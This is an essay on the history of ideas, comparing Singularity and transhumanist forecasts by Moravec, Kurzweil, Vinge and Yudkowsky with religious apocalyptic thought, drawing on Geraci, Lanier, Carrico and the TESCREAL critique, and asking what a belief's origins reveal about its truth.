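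### The apocalypse in Moravec and Kurzweil

Ancient apocalypses often addressed people in distress. 4 Ezra, written after the Romans had destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, asks why God lets the wicked prosper. The usual answer was that God would soon end the present world and make a better one. Geraci compares the robotics books to this pattern.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
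|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil powers | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new realm | God's kingdom, free of evil | Cyberspace, spreading through the universe |
| Transformed bodies | Glorified bodies that live forever | Uploaded minds in robot or virtual bodies |

There is good textual evidence for reading the Singularity as a religion in technical form. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, quotes Moravec's view that the worst aspect of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine", and called his work a "spiritual quest". Both men expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Moravec's timetable also resembles that of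 the Book of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before a new world replaces the old one. In Moravec's story, humanity enjoys a long retirement before the machines return to take over the planet.

But Moravec's story has no judgement. In Revelation the faithful receive a lasting reward, while Moravec's machines consume whoever falls behind, kind or cruel, and competition slowly erases even the people who upload themselves. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Moynihan argues that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends morality and leaves a universe that never had any of its own. By that standard Kurzweil described an apocalypse, and Moravec described something closer to an extinction preceded by a pleasant period.

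Geraci also claims that Jewish and Christian tradition caused these beliefs, which is harder to establish. People who fear death might want a better body whatever religion surrounds them. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals for new factory robots and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots share the Buddha-nature. The contrast suggests that religion influences how people think about robots, but Japan and America differ in many other ways, and Geraci admits that nobody knows how the religions of India, for example, might affect robotics there.

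### Vinge's wall

The word "apocalypse" originally meant an unveiling, and Revelation describes the new Jerusalem in enough detail to give its measurements. Vinge, by contrast, saw the Singularity as an opaque wall that hid the future. In an early passage, which Yudkowsky quotes as the place where he first met the word "Singularity", Vinge recalled extrapolating from present technology until he found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

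Vinge doesn't fit the rest of the pattern well either. He did not write as someone alienated from human life, and he wanted to be a thousand years away from the event. He could imagine a golden age, but he doubted that good and evil would still apply. The right term for his essay is one Geraci himself uses, "eschatological". In a book extract published by ThePrint, Geraci writes that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are really eschatological, since they show the end of the world without the new one that believers hope for. Vinge was still aware of the religious echo, because he closed the essay with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it outgrows our comprehension.

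This weakens the broader claim that belief in the Singularity as such is a disguised hope of heaven. It hardly affects Geraci's thesis, which rests on Moravec and Kurzweil. He and Robinson mention Vinge's essay only in a note, among side contributions.

In 1998 Yudkowsky said he would accept a painful death as his only reward. This resembles the teaching of Samuel Hopkins, an eighteenth-century New England minister, that a true Christian should be willing to be damned if God's glory required it. Moynihan offers a closer match in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who thought that perfecting intelligence would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

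Moynihan also finds Christian precedents for the cautious side. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection", and late medieval theologians worried about a God whose power had no moral limits, much as people now worry about a superintelligence. Christianity is so large and old that a historian can find precedents in it both for hurrying towards the end and for putting it off, so these resemblances are very weak evidence about which side is right.

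### People as patterns

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked a dogma he called "cybernetic totalism", which he said consisted of six beliefs. The first is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality. Another is that people are "no more than cybernetic patterns", which is close to what Moravec had said in defence of uploading. The last is that computers will soon overwhelm people and transform life on Earth, perhaps in about 2020.

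Lanier thought this belief did harm well before any superintelligence existed. Alan Turing had proposed that if a judge could not tell a computer's answers from a person's, the computer should count as intelligent. Lanier pointed out that the judge might instead have become less intelligent. He gave the example of people who borrow money they don't need so that a crude credit-scoring program will rate them well. Job applicants do the same today when they rewrite their CVs for screening software.

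Lanier was less successful in judging what computers could do. He wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software for a machine that could design its successors, and he mocked his colleagues for hoping that computers would become clever through something like evolution. Engineers have since come much of the way toward this goal through training, a related method, and the resulting systems now help build the next ones. Lanier's claim that AI was "a belief system instead of a technology" now looks wrong, although AI can be both.

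Some of the people Lanier criticised did not recognise themselves in his description. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed that subjective experience is real and important. On the Foresight Institute's website, under the headline *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, a contributor called "dk" complained that Lanier thought posthumanists must hate humanity. Lanier had once told dk that his own extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility".

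The critic Dale Carrico aimed at the vocabulary. On his blog, in Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he argued that futurists had taken three traditional attributes of God and made them sound technical:

- Omniscience became superintelligence.
- Omnipotence became "supercapacitation", which often meant a vastly longer life.
- Perfect goodness became "superabundance".

Theologians have never comfortably reconciled God's traditional attributes, such as omniscience and omnipotence. If God already knows everything that will happen, for instance, it is hard to see how he could do anything else. Carrico thought the technical versions of these attributes carried over the same incoherence and fear of being finite. He also thought they drew attention away from the ordinary work they depended on, such as shared science, public healthcare and fair distribution of wealth. He called the movement's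 organised wing a "Robot Cult".

The charge of incoherence fails, because the puzzles arise only for unlimited powers. A chess program can beat every human without playing perfectly, and a machine could know far more than people without knowing everything. Carrico's political point is better, because abundance does not guarantee that everyone gets a share. Even in Moravec's robot economy, pensions depended on taxes and voters.

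An anonymous reader objected that the label "Robot Cultist" should not cover everyone who thinks human-level AI is important and likely this century. The reader added that present choices depend on forecasts, arguing that if a five-year-old has a real chance of living a thousand years and a fifty-year-old has none, we have reason to put more effort into saving children. Carrico replied that he had nothing against foresight but wanted it to start from present problems and the variety of people they affect.

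### Pressing a button

Yudkowsky had anticipated the religious comparison. One of his *Singularitarian Principles*, Ultratechnology, defined the Singularity as a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He counted getting a result by pressing a button as technology and getting it by chanting a spell as magic. He thought anyone whose real aim was Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. People who merely believed the Singularity would set off Armageddon could still be Singularitarians, but he asked them to keep the two terms separate and preferably not to mention Armageddon.

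Yudkowsky also distinguished natural events from destiny. He wrote that destiny is what will happen whatever people do, whereas the Singularity would happen because people made it happen. This differs from the ancient texts, in which God has already fixed the outcome. But he didn't apply the distinction consistently, since he argued in the same document that someone was bound to create a greater intelligence eventually if humanity survived.

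In September 2000 a subscriber to the Extropians list, John Grigg, joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap. "This is not a cult," he wrote, and he claimed no authority over any other Singularitarian. Cult leaders say such things too, so the denial proves little. The list's archive is better evidence, because it shows that Sullivan, Hanson and Bostrom contradicted Yudkowsky in public for years without being thrown out, and that he eventually accepted part of what they had said.

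The principle governs methods, though, and Geraci's thesis is mainly about hopes. A person can build a machine by strictly natural means and still want from it what others want from God. In the same document, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of "the true Utopia", though he accepted that it might be unattainable. He said he was working to end child abuse, poverty, torture and death, but could not promise to succeed. He wrote that this work let him look any suffering person in the eye and live without the usual guilt of being comfortable in a rich country. Geraci describes such cases as an "authentic fake", a phrase he borrows from the historian of religions David Chidester for a sham religion that still gives people the community and sense of purpose that religions provide. "Fake" seems unfair to someone who never claimed to have a religion, but the rest of the description fits.

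### Eugenics and power

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a political charge against what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which comprises transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that much of the drive to build human-level AI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, the twentieth-century movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They say its prejudices survive among AI developers, who build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and talk about "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks that they can test properly. Globaia notes in a guide to the paper that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how closely they are connected to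 the movements.

There is evidence connecting transhumanism with eugenics and racism. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, calling it disgusting. The email claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. Such opinions could easily enter a movement that prized intelligence above almost everything.

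The connection to eugenics is weaker at other points. American states forcibly sterilised some 60,000 people, while More's principles ruled out coercion of any kind. The idea of machine successors also conflicts with the eugenicists' ranking of people. Moravec's robots would outcompete a professor as easily as anyone else, and Yudkowsky thought that the differences between humans would not register with a superintelligence. The two movements still share the assumption that greater intelligence gives a being a better claim to the future, which deserves criticism regardless of who held it first.

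The science journalist Adam Becker attacked a wider range of futurists in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. He argues that humanity's worst problems are mostly social and need social solutions, and he writes of Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists". The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) quotes these lines in *The penalty of Adams*, a furious review, and accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. These positions conflict only if preventing superintelligence is the sole reason to regulate the companies. Governments rightly stop firms from selling shares in perpetual motion machines, because such firms can ruin their investors even though the machines will never run.

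Ćirković argues more persuasively against Adam Kirsch, whose book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) pairs transhumanists with environmental thinkers who would welcome human extinction. In The American Scholar, Kirsch wrote that transhumanists regard humanity's replacement by a better species as a "worthy sacrifice". Ćirković answers that most living transhumanists think human extinction is neither necessary nor desirable, and the movement's founding documents support him. Kirsch's description does fit Moravec, and it fit Yudkowsky for a few years.

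Ćirković's biological argument is weaker. He says that new forms of life need not destroy old ones, since bacteria flourished after complex cells evolved and birds did well alongside mammals. Coexistence is therefore possible but not guaranteed, as Moravec's example of the South American marsupials shows. Ćirković also complains that Kirsch quotes St Paul's promise that "we shall be changed" without treating it as one of transhumanism's cultural roots. This complaint supports Geraci's view, which is surprising from a defender of the movement.

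### What a belief's origins can show

Critics who compare the Singularity to religion are strongest when they explain why the idea attracted people. Kirsch observes that apocalyptic thinking gives the present enormous importance, because everything depends on what happens now. That would appeal to a clever seventeen-year-old on the early internet, and to an engineer who wants his work to matter.

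They can also show who benefits, though the answer depends on the period. More and Bell made fifty photocopies of their first issue and had no industry to protect. By 2010 Geraci could point to a congressional report that discussed the Singularity when explaining the importance of nanotechnology, and to Singularity University, which had Google's money, a NASA campus and over 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places. He found much less influence on the research itself. Many people at Moravec's old institute told him they had never discussed such claims. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls that Moravec, by then at a company that made warehouse robots, emailed that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

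None of this shows that the forecast is false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis, but Lemaître was right. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, and medical researchers still use his statistical methods because they work. Geraci does not claim that the religious parallels refute the forecast, and says the ideas matter whether or not they are plausible. Moynihan also insists that religious echoes do not make the risks from AI any less real.

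A person's motive for believing a forecast can weaken their endorsement as evidence. Suppose a forecast seems 50 per cent likely to be true. A man who longs for immortality would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false, so his endorsement raises the chance only to about 53 per cent. A neutral expert who would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if true and 30 per cent if false raises it to 75 per cent. Kurzweil hoped to live until technology could reverse ageing, which he expected in the 2010s, so readers had reason to discount that date even before the forecast failed.

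Readers can't dismiss Vinge's forecast of a fast transition as a wish, because he hoped he was wrong. Fear can also distort judgement, and Geraci and Robinson report Beth Singler's argument that anxiety lies behind both the hopeful and the despairing visions of AI. But readers still have to examine Vinge's reasons.

How people respond when their predicted dates pass is a better test of whether they hold a faith. Geraci and Robinson describe a conference on AI and the apocalypse in Bedford, England, held on the lawn of the former Panacea Society, whose members believed that the Garden of Eden had stood there. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return. Yudkowsky, by contrast, gave up his central argument within about five years. Vinge's predicted range for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence ends in 2030. If it has not arrived by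 then, his readers will have to revise the forecast or keep waiting.
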